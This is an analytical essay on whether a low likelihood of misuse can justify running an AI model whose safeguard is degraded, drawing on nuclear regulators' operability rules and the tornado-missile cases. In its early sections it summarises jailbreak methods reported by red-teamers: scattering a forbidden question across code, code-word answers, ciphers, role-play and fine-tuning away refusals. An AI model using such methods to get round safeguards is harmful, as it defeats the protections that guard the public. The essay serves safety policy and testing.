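# Whether low misuse likelihood can justify accepting a degraded AI safeguard

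## The argument from low likelihood

Companies that build large AI models add safeguards against misuse, which prevent, detect or limit the harm people can deliberately do with a model. Sometimes a safeguard stops protecting as well as its makers specified, for example because someone finds a way of wording requests that gets past it, or because an engineer switches it off and it stays off. The developer then has to decide whether to keep the model running. One argument for doing so, the low-likelihood argument, is that hardly anyone ever tries to cause serious harm with the model, so a weak safeguard will hardly ever matter. Nuclear regulators are familiar with a similar argument, since much of the safety equipment in a power station is there for accidents that almost never happen.

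*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, defines misuse fairly narrowly, as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Its example is a hacker who uses the system to attack critical infrastructure. A wrong answer to an honest medical question is not misuse under this definition, no matter how much damage it causes.

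### Safeguards and the ways they weaken

The most basic safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests and proper refusals, or rewards answers that human or AI raters approve, until the model declines harmful requests by default. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, this training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. Anyone who finds the right approach can still reach them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a safeguard, and common ones put the request into a cipher, wrap it in role-play or break it into steps that each look innocent. People who can fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) can undo its refusals, sometimes with only a few dozen examples.

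Developers therefore add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such monitors as standard on the most advanced models. Classifiers have their own weaknesses, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail. An earlier design at Anthropic used one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer separately. Testers got past it by scattering a forbidden question across the functions of a harmless-looking computer program and having the model reassemble it. They also had the model answer in code words, with chemical reagents renamed as food flavourings, so that the answer looked innocent without the question. A new classifier that checks the answer together with the question cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities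 by about half, from 13 in 695,000 test queries to 2 in 226,000, though the new rate is uncertain because it rests on only two cases.

Such attacks also reduced the model's performance. On a set of difficult science questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. A safeguard with a known bypass may therefore still offer some protection. It makes sense to distinguish a degraded safeguard, which still exists but protects less than its specification requires, from an unavailable one, which is off, out of service or absent.

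Access controls let the developer decide who may use a model and how much they may use it. A user in a blocked country can get around a location check with a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from. Identity checks are harder to evade, but they also burden legitimate users. A developer may also give vetted researchers, such as those working on vaccines, a version with weaker refusals. This deliberately disables part of the refusal training for those users, so protection depends on the vetting.

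Monitoring patterns across many conversations can expose a user who gathers dangerous information piece by piece, even when no single request triggers a classifier, unless the user spreads the work over several accounts. Once monitoring identifies a bad actor, the developer can ban the account. OpenAI banned several accounts tied to state-backed campaigns, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), but the people behind such schemes typically planned them with ChatGPT and carried them out with other models, so a ban on one service took away only some of their tools.

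A safeguard can weaken even if the company doesn't change it. Its effectiveness can fall when attackers invent a new method, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. A linear probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations and takes very little compute, generally needs retraining for each new model version. The usual remedy is defence in depth, which means using several independent layers so that no single failure leads to the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model surrounded by input filters, output filters and content monitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) adds that for layering to work, the layers must fail independently of each other. At present they do so only in part, because splitting a request into innocent steps is a known way past both refusal training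 and classifiers.

### How often attempts come, and how often the safeguard fails

The harm to expect from misuse in a year is a product of three quantities:

expected harm per year = number of serious attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

"Expected" here means an average over many possible years. The low-likelihood argument is about the number of attempts. Safety engineers would call each attempt a demand, an event that requires the safeguard to act. They distinguish the rate of demands from failure on demand, the probability that the safeguard does not act when a demand comes. A low rate of demands is no evidence that the safeguard will act, just as rare fires in a warehouse are no evidence that its sprinklers have water.

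Outsiders can roughly measure failure on demand for AI safeguards. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI safety startup Gray Swan, gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In reports from November 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance for help with chemical weapons and 6.2% for help with biological weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance for chemical weapons.

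Each attempt in the tracker is a single attack, and a patient adversary will make more than one. If twenty attempts were independent and each had a 5.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 69% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weakened under sustained pressure. The formula should count the whole campaign as one demand, however many prompts it includes.

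Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, ran campaigns of roughly this kind against the consumer versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini that were current in spring 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that all four refused at first but produced an attack plan in under 12 hours once the investigators turned to jailbreaks. The safeguards therefore failed on every demand, though the number of demands was very small. An attacker with a plan still has to carry it out, so the success probability in the formula has to account for everything that can go wrong after the plan is produced.

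The strength of safeguards also varies a great deal between models, regardless of how many would-be attackers there are. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, reports a test of four models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

In this argument, misuse likelihood means how often serious attempts occur. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks by severity and likelihood, but it uses "likelihood" differently. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the term there means how easy a jailbreak is to find and turn into a weapon, and a jailbreak can be very easy to find even in a year when nobody dangerous is looking for one.

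### The four premises and an invented case

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Serious attempts to cause harm with the system are rare.
2. A degraded safeguard adds harm only when such an attempt comes.
3. So the expected added harm is small.
4. A small enough expected harm is acceptable.

Premises 1 and 2 do not guarantee premise 3, because the rate of attempts is only one of the three factors multiplied to get expected harm. In an invented example, serious attempts to cause mass death with a certain model occur 0.05 times a year, or once every twenty years. An attempt has a 0.1% chance of success while the safeguard works and a 2% chance without it. Each successful attempt kills 10,000 people.

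| Invented case | With the safeguard | Without it | Added by the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Probability of success | 0.1% | 2% | 1.9 percentage points |
| Catastrophes per year | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.00095 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 |

Most decades would have no serious attempts, and 98 in 100 attempts would fail even without any safeguard. Losing the safeguard still adds 9.5 expected deaths a year, so rare attempts do not by themselves mean a small expected harm. With the other numbers unchanged, that figure would fall below one death a year only if serious attempts were rarer than one in 190 years.

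The average of 9.5 deaths also doesn't describe any actual year. Without the safeguard, about 999 years in 1,000 would pass with no catastrophe, and 10,000 people would die in the remaining one. A developer that has had a few years without a catastrophe would probably have had them whether or not the safeguard worked.

The table simplifies in the argument's favour by keeping the number of attempts at 0.05 in both columns, which assumes that would-be attackers don't respond when a safeguard stops working. That assumption holds for accidents, but people may notice the failure and make more attempts.

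The conclusion reverses with other invented numbers. Suppose each successful misuse did $10,000 of damage and killed nobody. Losing the safeguard would then add $9.50 of expected damage a year, and it would be strange to take a useful model offline for that. The argument is sound enough when the harm per success is modest, but it is less reliable for catastrophic harms, because it multiplies a very large number by a very small one and an error in either can change the conclusion.

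### What speaks for the argument

No safeguard is perfect, so every developer of a capable model already accepts some risk of misuse. Cunningham and colleagues also say that no defence is perfect, and their own work supports this. Testers in their bounty programme found no single jailbreak that got full answers to every target question from a two-stage version of the new classifiers, but expert testers outside the programme did find such jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. If developers had to shut down a model over every known weakness, it is hard to see how any advanced model could stay in service.

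Safeguards also hinder honest users. Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, about one exchange in 260, and added 23% to the computing cost. The latest system in that line flags 0.05%, about one in 2,000. In cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately accepts blocking more legitimate requests. It describes a "safety margin" around the classifiers of its Claude Fable 5 model, which means they block some requests that are probably benign. Fable 5 also blocks penetration testing, in which security staff break into systems with the owner's permission to find vulnerabilities, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors. A developer that tightened its classifiers or withdrew the model every time a safeguard weakened would hinder defenders more.

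Engineers cannot fix every weakness at once, so someone has to decide which to fix first. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, on which each level is several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of the other factors. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw in December 2021 would have counted as serious, on the example's assumption that no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

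This argument relies on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what people can already do with other tools. Low marginal risk is a better reason to leave a weakness alone than the rarity of attackers, because a developer can check it. None of the four scores on Anthropic's scale measures how many people are trying to misuse a system.

### Four questions inside one decision

"May the model keep running?" contains four questions, and the low-likelihood argument tends to answer them all at once.

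Whether a safeguard works depends on its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when someone attempts misuse. That probability is the same whether attempts come daily or once a century. Nuclear regulators assess safeguards by assuming that the event they guard against occurs. Asking whether the safeguard works tests premise 2, because a safeguard may already be broken even if it adds no harm until someone attacks.

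Expected harm builds up over time, so premise 3 can be true if the developer repairs the safeguard within a weekend but false if the repair takes a year. Developers now largely set their own deadlines for repairs. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on his experience as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He says the companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but contest their severity, choose their own timelines and do not guarantee that they will act.

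Whether the weakness may stay depends on premise 4, and there are few standards to hold a developer to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI companies' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit among the things the Forum's members still have to determine, with public discussion. Until someone sets a numerical threshold, there is none against which to judge 9.5 expected deaths a year.

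The question of what response must remain for events the safeguard was never designed for bears on premise 1, because an estimate that attempts are rare covers only the kinds of attempt that somebody thought of. Every safeguard has limited coverage. Fable 5's cyber classifiers, for instance, do not cover fraud or social engineering that involves no malware, and a low rate of hacking attempts would not show how often people try those. Premise 1 also depends on whether misuse is rare in the way accidents are, and on whether anyone can estimate its rate.

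## Whether a rarely needed safeguard still has to work

A nuclear power station has emergency pumps, valves and diesel generators that may never face a real accident. When one develops a fault, the company that runs the plant must decide whether it still counts as working. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells its inspectors how to check these decisions in Inspection Manual Chapter 0326, *Operability Determinations* (2019). Under this guidance, the company may not count a faulty pump as working on the grounds that the accident it is there for is unlikely.

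### How the NRC defines equipment that works

A plant's operating licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that has to work for the plant to run safely and the steps operators must take when any of it doesn't work. Each item has a specified safety function, which is the job the plant's licensing documents assign to it. An emergency pump, for instance, might have to deliver a certain flow of water for a certain number of hours after a pipe breaks. The pump is operable if it can do that job and if everything it depends on, such as its power supply, cooling water and controls, can support it.

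Operators can presume that operable equipment stays operable until they have evidence to the contrary. A fault ends that presumption if it would have more than a trivial effect on the equipment's ability to do its job during an accident, but a mere question or concern does not. A licensed senior operator on the shift then makes an operability determination, deciding whether there is reasonable assurance that the equipment can do its job. The evidence can come from analysis, tests, past events or engineering judgment. The NRC expects a high degree of confidence, though not certainty, and it recognises no state between operable and inoperable.

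If the answer is no, the operator declares the equipment inoperable and follows the steps in the technical specifications, which don't always include an immediate shutdown. Safety systems commonly have two trains, separate sets of equipment that can each do the job, and the specifications typically let the plant keep running with only one working train for a limited time.

Equipment can be degraded and still operable. An earlier version of the chapter, *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality or Safety* (2015), called such equipment "operable but degraded or nonconforming". The 2019 edition no longer defines that term but still accepts that a fault may raise the chance of failure without removing reasonable assurance. For example, a heat exchanger with a small leak in one of its many tubes can usually still do its job, so the company can keep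 using it if an analysis confirms this. But the specifications allow no leak through the walls of piping that holds the reactor's own cooling water. If operators cannot isolate such a leak, they should declare the component inoperable.

Routine tests can miss an important fault. In an example from the 2015 edition, a diesel generator passes its monthly test, which lasts a few hours, but vibration data from one of its bearings show that it could not run for the 30 days required in an accident. The NRC wants the company to assess the generator's operability immediately, even though it might pass several more monthly tests.

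### Assuming that the accident happens

Section 08.06 of the chapter covers probabilistic risk assessment, a method that estimates how often accidents happen and how they might unfold. The NRC calls it a valuable tool but does not accept it for deciding whether equipment is operable. By definition, operable equipment must be capable of doing its safety job, which "inherently assumes that the event occurs" and that the plant will need the job done. An estimate of how often the event occurs is inconsistent with that assumption, so the NRC does not allow operability decisions to use the probability of accidents or of external events such as earthquakes.

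The rest of the section allows risk assessment for other decisions. Operators can use it to judge how quickly they need to decide on operability and correct a fault. They can also use it to determine how much a piece of equipment matters to safety, which affects the timing. An engineer may therefore use the rarity of an accident to argue that a pump can wait longer for repair, but not to argue that the pump works.

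Operability depends on a conditional probability, the chance that the equipment works if the event occurs. The expected number of disasters per year is unconditional, because it also depends on how often the event occurs. In the invented case of attempts to cause mass death with an AI model, an attempt had a 2% chance of success without the safeguard and 0.1% with it. The working safeguard therefore lets through 5% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, which is its rate of failure on demand. Suppose a bypass raises this failure rate to 50%. The table shows how often catastrophes would then occur on average, at two rates of attempts.

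| Safeguard | Failure on demand | Success per attempt | Catastrophes, with one attempt in 20 years | Catastrophes, with one attempt in 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 5% | 0.1% | One in 20,000 years | One in 2,000,000 years |
| Bypassed | 50% | 1% | One in 2,000 years | One in 200,000 years |
| Absent | 100% | 2% | One in 1,000 years | One in 100,000 years |

The number of catastrophes depends heavily on the rate of attempts. A model with no safeguard, in a world with one attempt every 2,000 years, would lead to a fifth as many catastrophes as a model with a working safeguard in a world with one attempt every 20 years. The unprotected model may well be safer, but that doesn't mean it has a working safeguard.

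Conditions at the plant can still affect what the equipment has to do. The NRC gives the example of a ventilation system that safety equipment may need in summer but not in winter. In cold weather, the equipment could do its job during an accident without the ventilation. This exception still assumes that the accident happens, and doesn't depend on accidents being rarer in winter.

There is another reason to leave rarity out, which the NRC does not give in section 08.06. A plant's designers already know that major pipe breaks are rare when they decide the plant needs a pump in case one happens, so their rarity is not a new reason to excuse a broken pump later.

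### Backups and human substitutes

Many of the NRC's design criteria require a safety system to do its job even if one component fails. If a plant's licensing documents include such a criterion, the company must evaluate the loss of a backup, even if the remaining equipment could do the job alone. Several failures with a single cause count as one.

That definition would be useful for AI developers who rely on layers of safeguards. If an attacker got past both refusal training and a classifier by splitting up a request, that would count as a single failure. So a developer could not claim that its system withstands a single failure just because it has two layers.

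Equipment must also survive the accident it is there for. In the NRC's example, a broken pipe whips around and knocks out a pump. If a newly found fault means that the accident would disable the pump in this way, the pump is inoperable, even if it has run perfectly until then. A classifier has a similar weakness if it handles ordinary traffic well but fails against wording an attacker designed to beat it.

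Nuclear plant operators sometimes propose to do by hand what a broken automatic system would have done. The NRC does not let them call the system operable on this basis if the automatic action protects a safety limit, which is a limit on an important reactor variable. For other functions, the operator has to consider whether a person could recognise the signal, reach the controls and act in time. It should write procedures and train staff before switching to manual action, and should end the manual action promptly once engineers have fixed the automatic system.

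An AI developer whose classifier has failed might offer to have staff review suspicious conversations instead. A reviewer who reads a conversation the next morning might adequately replace a classifier meant to find accounts to ban, but cannot replace one meant to block answers before users see them.

### A classifier with a known bypass

To apply the NRC's test to a classifier, a developer first has to write down what the classifier is supposed to do. "Prevents misuse" is too vague, because almost any classifier prevents some misuse. Suppose the specification lists a set of questions about making biological weapons and requires the classifier to stop at least 95% of sustained attempts by skilled users to get full answers to them. Suppose outside researchers then report a jailbreak.

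The developer should test the reported jailbreak on its own system, since a report alone would not end the presumption that the classifier works. If the jailbreak works, the developer needs to find out how much of the specified job the classifier can still do. The classifier might be degraded but operable if the bypass takes an expert weeks and produces only fragments of an answer. It would be inoperable if anyone could copy a short prompt and get full answers to every question on the list.

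Testers can show that the classifier still works by attacking it as the specification describes. They would have to try variations of the jailbreak for as long as a real attacker might. A test that sends one prompt at a time could miss a weakness that appears only over a long conversation, much as the monthly test missed the failing bearing. The NRC also rejects repeated testing as proof of operability when the cause of the earlier failure is unknown. This matters for AI models because the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next, so a developer that kept rerunning a failed test would probably get a pass eventually.

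When attempts are rare, a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that the classifier works. At a rate of one attempt every 20 years, the chance of such a year is 99.995% with the working safeguard in the table and 99.95% with the bypassed one. Five realistic test attacks would be far more informative. If the attacks are independent, the working safeguard would block all five about 77% of the time and the bypassed one about 3% of the time. Five blocked attacks are therefore about 25 times as likely if the safeguard works. Roughly 7,000 years without a catastrophe would provide equally strong evidence.

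Misuse attempts provide evidence of whether a safeguard works. If a developer has recorded forty serious attempts and the classifier blocked every one, that is operating experience of the kind the NRC accepts, provided the developer would have noticed any that got through. A developer that faces hardly any attempts has very little of this experience, so it relies more on testing.

The test is easier to evade in AI than in nuclear power. A nuclear plant's technical specifications are part of its licence, and the company needs a licence amendment to change them. An AI developer that writes its own specification could call a bypassed classifier operable by lowering the requirements the classifier has to meet. The test would be of little use unless the developer had committed to the specification before anyone found the bypass.

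### Whether the rule ignores real risk

Someone might object that requiring a rarely needed safeguard to work is a formality. If a pump would make a difference only once in 100,000 years, a plant that runs without it for a month is hardly more dangerous, and shutting the plant down has risks of its own. The NRC accepts that following the specifications can sometimes do more harm than good. A company may ask it not to enforce them when compliance would force a shutdown without a corresponding benefit to health and safety, or when a shutdown during severe weather could make an already weak power grid worse. For a time, the NRC chose not to enforce them over gaps in plants' protection against debris thrown by tornadoes.

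The pump is still inoperable in these cases. The company must acknowledge the fault and argue that the plant should keep running anyway, and the NRC can refuse. The 2015 edition keeps operability separate from repair so that the difficulty of planning a repair does not influence the decision on whether the equipment works.

The rule doesn't require engineers to be pessimistic about the equipment either. When they assess a damaged structure, they may use the measured strength of its concrete instead of the lower design minimum, as well as newer, more realistic methods of calculation. The NRC allows both because they concern what the equipment can do, which the probability of the event doesn't affect.

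The objection still has some force, because once operators declare equipment inoperable, they have to take the steps in the specifications, often by a deadline. A company may spend money, and perhaps take on some risk, over a fault that hardly matters. But the company that judges its own equipment also loses money when the plant stops, and outsiders would struggle to check its estimate of how likely a very rare event is. If that estimate could decide whether equipment counts as working, almost any fault in an emergency system would be acceptable, since nearly all of these systems exist for rare events. An AI developer that adopted the rule would have to record that its classifier no longer met the specification before giving its reasons for keeping the model online.

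### The rule in 2026

The 2019 edition of Chapter 0326 was still in force in late August 2026, when the NRC (2026) listed that edition in the contents of its inspection manual. *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), an inspection procedure that took effect on 1 July, also refers inspectors to the chapter. Inspectors review at least 13 of a company's decisions a year at a plant with one reactor. They use risk to choose which decisions to review, but they judge operability by whether the equipment can do its job.

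Other NRC rules are changing quickly. An executive order of May 2025 gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its regulations (Power Magazine, *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, 2026). Two of the rules it has since finalised have little to do with operability. One concerns the use of data from government reactor projects (ExecutiveGov, *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*), and the other concerns licensing hearings (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

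In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting companies use probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change to a plant needs no prior NRC approval, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The existing approval rules already apply to temporary changes that compensate for a fault. Under the proposal, the probability of an accident could therefore help determine whether a company needs approval for such a change, but it would not show that the faulty equipment works.

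The proposal would also define "design basis event" in the regulations, to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reports that the final rule is expected in December. The regulations could change further, because the NRC proposed another overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight in September, as Goldberg (2026) reported in *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

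The definition matters because an operability determination assumes that a design basis event occurs. If a plant's design basis leaves out an event because it is too unlikely, equipment does not have to work in that event to count as operable. Low likelihood can therefore be a legitimate reason for limiting what a safeguard has to withstand. An AI developer could, for instance, specify that a classifier has to stop lone amateurs but not foreign intelligence services. The developer would have to set that limit openly and in advance, and if an amateur then got past the classifier, it could not excuse the failure by saying that such amateurs are rare.

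## When a lasting weakness may be accepted

In the 2010s, a number of nuclear plants in the United States turned out to lack tornado protection that their licensing documents required. Pipes, vents and cables that should have been behind concrete or steel had been exposed for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let some of the plants stay that way permanently, partly because tornadoes so rarely hit a reactor. This is the strongest precedent for accepting a degraded AI safeguard because misuse is unlikely, but the NRC relied on much more than the rarity of tornadoes.

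### The missing barriers

The NRC's design criteria require equipment that matters to safety to keep working through severe natural events, including tornadoes. A tornado can throw planks, pipes and building debris at a nuclear plant. Engineers call these objects tornado missiles, and plants usually guard against them with thick walls and barriers.

In June 2015 the NRC reminded companies of this requirement and gave examples of plants that didn't meet it. Staff at Shearon Harris, a one-reactor plant in North Carolina, then walked the site looking for gaps. According to the NRC's *Shearon Harris Nuclear Power Plant, Unit 1* (2019), the exposed items included the exhaust pipe of an emergency pump, fuel lines for the backup diesel generators, electrical conduits, and valves in the main steam system.

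It wasn't always clear that a plant had broken a rule. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation, objected that many licensing documents describe tornado protection only in general terms. NEI's *Tornado Missile Risk Evaluator (TMRE) Industry Guidance Document* (2017) attributes this partly to the NRC's requirements, which changed a great deal over the years.

The operability test assumes that a tornado occurs, so equipment that flying debris could disable was likely to fail it. The technical specifications could then have required the plant to shut down. To avoid this, the NRC issued Enforcement Guidance Memorandum 15-002 on 10 June 2015, which allowed it to refrain from enforcing the shutdown requirement for a limited time.

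The NRC based this decision on an upper bound it calculated in 2014, which Nieh (2019) later summarised for the agency's regional offices in *Closeout of Low Safety Significant/Low Risk Concerns*. The analysts assumed that tornado debris would destroy all the emergency cooling equipment, with no chance of repair. Even in the worst tornado region, tornadoes would then damage a reactor core at most once in 2,500 years on average. Under its guidance on urgent safety problems, the NRC uses a higher frequency, once in 1,000 years, to decide whether a plant must shut down immediately.

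This calculation is close to a pure low-likelihood argument, since it treats the protection as worthless and relies on the rarity of tornadoes. But it only justified giving the plants time.

### What the plants had to do in the meantime

The NRC's *Enforcement Discretion for Tornado Missile Protection Nonconformance* is an early draft of the policy, and the final terms may differ. Under the draft, if the exposed equipment was inoperable, the company could try to make it operable again with compensating measures, which are temporary substitutes for the missing protection. The NRC would hold off on enforcing a shutdown only if the company couldn't do this in the time its technical specifications allowed.

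The draft set a series of deadlines, counted from the discovery of the gap:

| Deadline | What the company had to submit or finish |
|---|---|
| 7 days | A description of the equipment it might lose and how likely that was |
| 30 days | A full description of its compensating measures |
| 90 days | Confirmation that the short-term measures were in place |
| 6 months | A plan and schedule for restoring full compliance |
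| 3 years from the NRC's reminder | All permanent repairs |

The compensating measures depended on the weather. During tornado season, plants would stop optional maintenance on certain safety equipment so that the backups were available when most likely to be needed. When forecasters issued a tornado watch, staff would tie down or remove loose objects, and when a warning followed, they would wait in safe places close to where they might have to act. A plant that missed the final deadline would have to follow its technical specifications, including any requirement to shut down. The NRC would still assess the original failure to build the barriers as a possible violation.

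An AI developer would find it hard to copy the weather-dependent measures, because nobody issues a warning a few hours before a serious misuse attempt.

The policy caused some confusion. After companies asked how to classify equipment once they had put the measures in place, the NRC published its *Clarification of Licensee Actions in Support of Enforcement Guidance for Tornado-Generated Missiles* (2016). It revised both the policy and the guidance the following year. In *Enforcement Discretion for Tornado-Generated Missile Protection Noncompliance, Revision 1* (2017), the NRC gave companies a way to extend the grace period and reminded them to keep handling operability through their normal repair programmes. The revised policy was due to expire on 10 June 2020, five years after the original memorandum.

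### Calculating the added risk

Many companies didn't want to build the missing barriers. In 2017 the NEI published a method, the Tornado Missile Risk Evaluator, for working out whether they needed to. The NEI estimated that applying it would take a plant 400 to 700 hours of work.

Staff first list the exposed equipment and count the objects near the plant that a tornado could throw. The method's standard figure is 240,000 objects within 2,500 feet, or about 760 metres, and a plant can use it if its own count is lower. Analysts then estimate how often tornadoes of each strength hit the site. For each exposed item, they calculate the chance that debris disables it in such a tornado:

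chance of failure = chance that one object hits one square foot × number of objects × exposed area × chance that a hit disables the item

Suppose each object has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting any given square foot of a pipe during a tornado. With 240,000 objects and 10 square feet of exposed pipe, if any hit would destroy the pipe, the chance of losing it is about 0.24%.

Losing a pipe doesn't necessarily damage the reactor, because other equipment may do the same job. Analysts therefore enter these failure chances into the plant's probabilistic risk assessment. They run the model once with all the barriers the plant's licensing documents require, and once with the barriers it actually has. The difference between the results is the risk that the missing barriers add.

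The method makes several pessimistic assumptions, such as that every tornado cuts off outside power permanently and that workers can't complete tasks outside the strongest buildings in the first hour. This kind of pessimism can be misleading, because if the model assumes that a lot of equipment fails even with the barriers in place, the barriers will seem to make little difference. Harris therefore also ran a check that set the risk with full protection to zero, so that all the remaining tornado risk counted against the missing barriers.

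AI developers face the same problem when they estimate marginal risk. A developer that assumes attackers can already get most of what they need elsewhere will find that a broken safeguard adds very little risk. The assumption may be correct, but the developer should also estimate the added risk without it.

### The NRC's limits on added risk

The NEI took its acceptance criteria from Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's general guide to using risk assessment when a company wants to change its plant's licensing basis (the requirements and commitments that apply to the plant). The NRC used the guide's second revision for Harris. It had replaced that revision in January 2018 with a third, which keeps the same basic approach and numerical limits.

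The limits apply to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down, and to large early releases, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can get away. The limits for large early releases are ten times stricter than those for core damage.

| Added core damage per year | Added large early releases per year | The NRC's usual position |
|---|---|---|
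| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Less than 1 in 10,000,000 | Very small, and generally acceptable |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Acceptable only if the plant's total risk is low enough |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in 1,000,000 | Not normally acceptable |

A change that meets the limits must also satisfy the five principles in the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (second revision, 2011). It must comply with current regulations unless the company openly asks for an exemption. It must preserve defence in depth and leave sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals, under which nuclear power should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks people face. The company must also monitor the change's effects.

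The NRC considered a looser policy that would have let companies drop almost any measure that wasn't necessary for adequate protection and wasn't worth its cost. It decided against this because risk estimates are uncertain and engineers keep finding new safety problems even in a mature industry. The NRC also expects companies to track the combined effect of their changes, so that many small increases in risk don't add up to a large one.

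Some requests exceed the limits. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* recounts how the power company Duke asked for two more years to comply with a fire-protection standard. The NRC refused because the added risk of core damage was about four times the largest increase it would accept at a plant with very low total risk, and 40 times the limit for a plant with high total risk. Based on the limits in the table, the added risk was roughly one in 25,000 a year, and a fire serious enough to damage the core would still have been unlikely in those two years.

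### The decision on Shearon Harris

Duke, which also runs Shearon Harris, applied in October 2017 to use the NEI's method there. The NRC approved the application on 29 March 2019. These were the results for tornadoes:

| Events per year | With the required barriers | As built | Added by the missing barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 5.23 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.46 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Large early release | 5.55 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.78 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

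The missing barriers increased the risk of core damage from tornadoes by about 4%, or one extra case in 43 million years. That is about a fortieth of the NRC's limit for a very small increase. The check that attributed all the tornado risk to the missing barriers gave a result of roughly half the limit. The added risk also stayed very small when Duke doubled the number of flying objects in the model.

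The rarity of tornadoes accounts for only part of this result. In the NRC's 2014 calculation, which left out any help from surviving equipment, core damage could occur as often as once in 2,500 years. That is 400 times the limit for a very small increase. Tornadoes may be less frequent at Harris than in the region used for that calculation, but much of the gap between the two results arises because most debris would miss the exposed items, and if some of them failed, other equipment could still cool the reactor.

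The NRC checked that this other equipment was there. The exposed items were spread around the site, so a single piece of debris was unlikely to disable many of them. If debris damaged one of two matching sets of safety equipment, the NRC had reasonable assurance that the other would be available. The containment, the reinforced building around the reactor, was also a strong barrier. Duke conceded that the plant had slightly less defence in depth than it should have had, but judged the effect negligible, and the NRC accepted this.

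The approval allowed Duke to use the method only for gaps that it discovered in protection the plant was already supposed to have. Duke couldn't use the method to remove an existing barrier, or to avoid building one when it modified the plant. It had to reassess the risk if, for instance, a new warehouse would push the number of loose objects above the figure in the analysis. Gaps that the NRC had accepted would generally still count as gaps in later calculations, so that their combined risk stayed visible.

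The arrangement is more lenient when a future calculation exceeds the limit. Duke may first refine the inputs, for example with better data or a more detailed model of how walls shield a pipe, and has to ask the NRC for approval only if the result is still too high. Refining the inputs is good for accuracy, but a company has little reason to do it when the result is already low enough. Errors that make the risk look too high are therefore more likely to be corrected than errors that make it look too low.

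### Closing the remaining cases

The NRC approved the method at two other plants in 2019, Vogtle in Georgia and Grand Gulf in Mississippi. At Grand Gulf, it placed similar limits on future use of the method.

On 28 February 2019, the NRC also wrote to the industry about resolving the remaining tornado cases, aiming to close them that year. Nieh explained in his memo of the same day that a company needed to do nothing more if its plant turned out to meet its existing licensing basis. Otherwise it had to modify the plant, change the licensing basis or ask for an exemption. The NRC didn't offer the option of leaving both the gap and the requirement unchanged.

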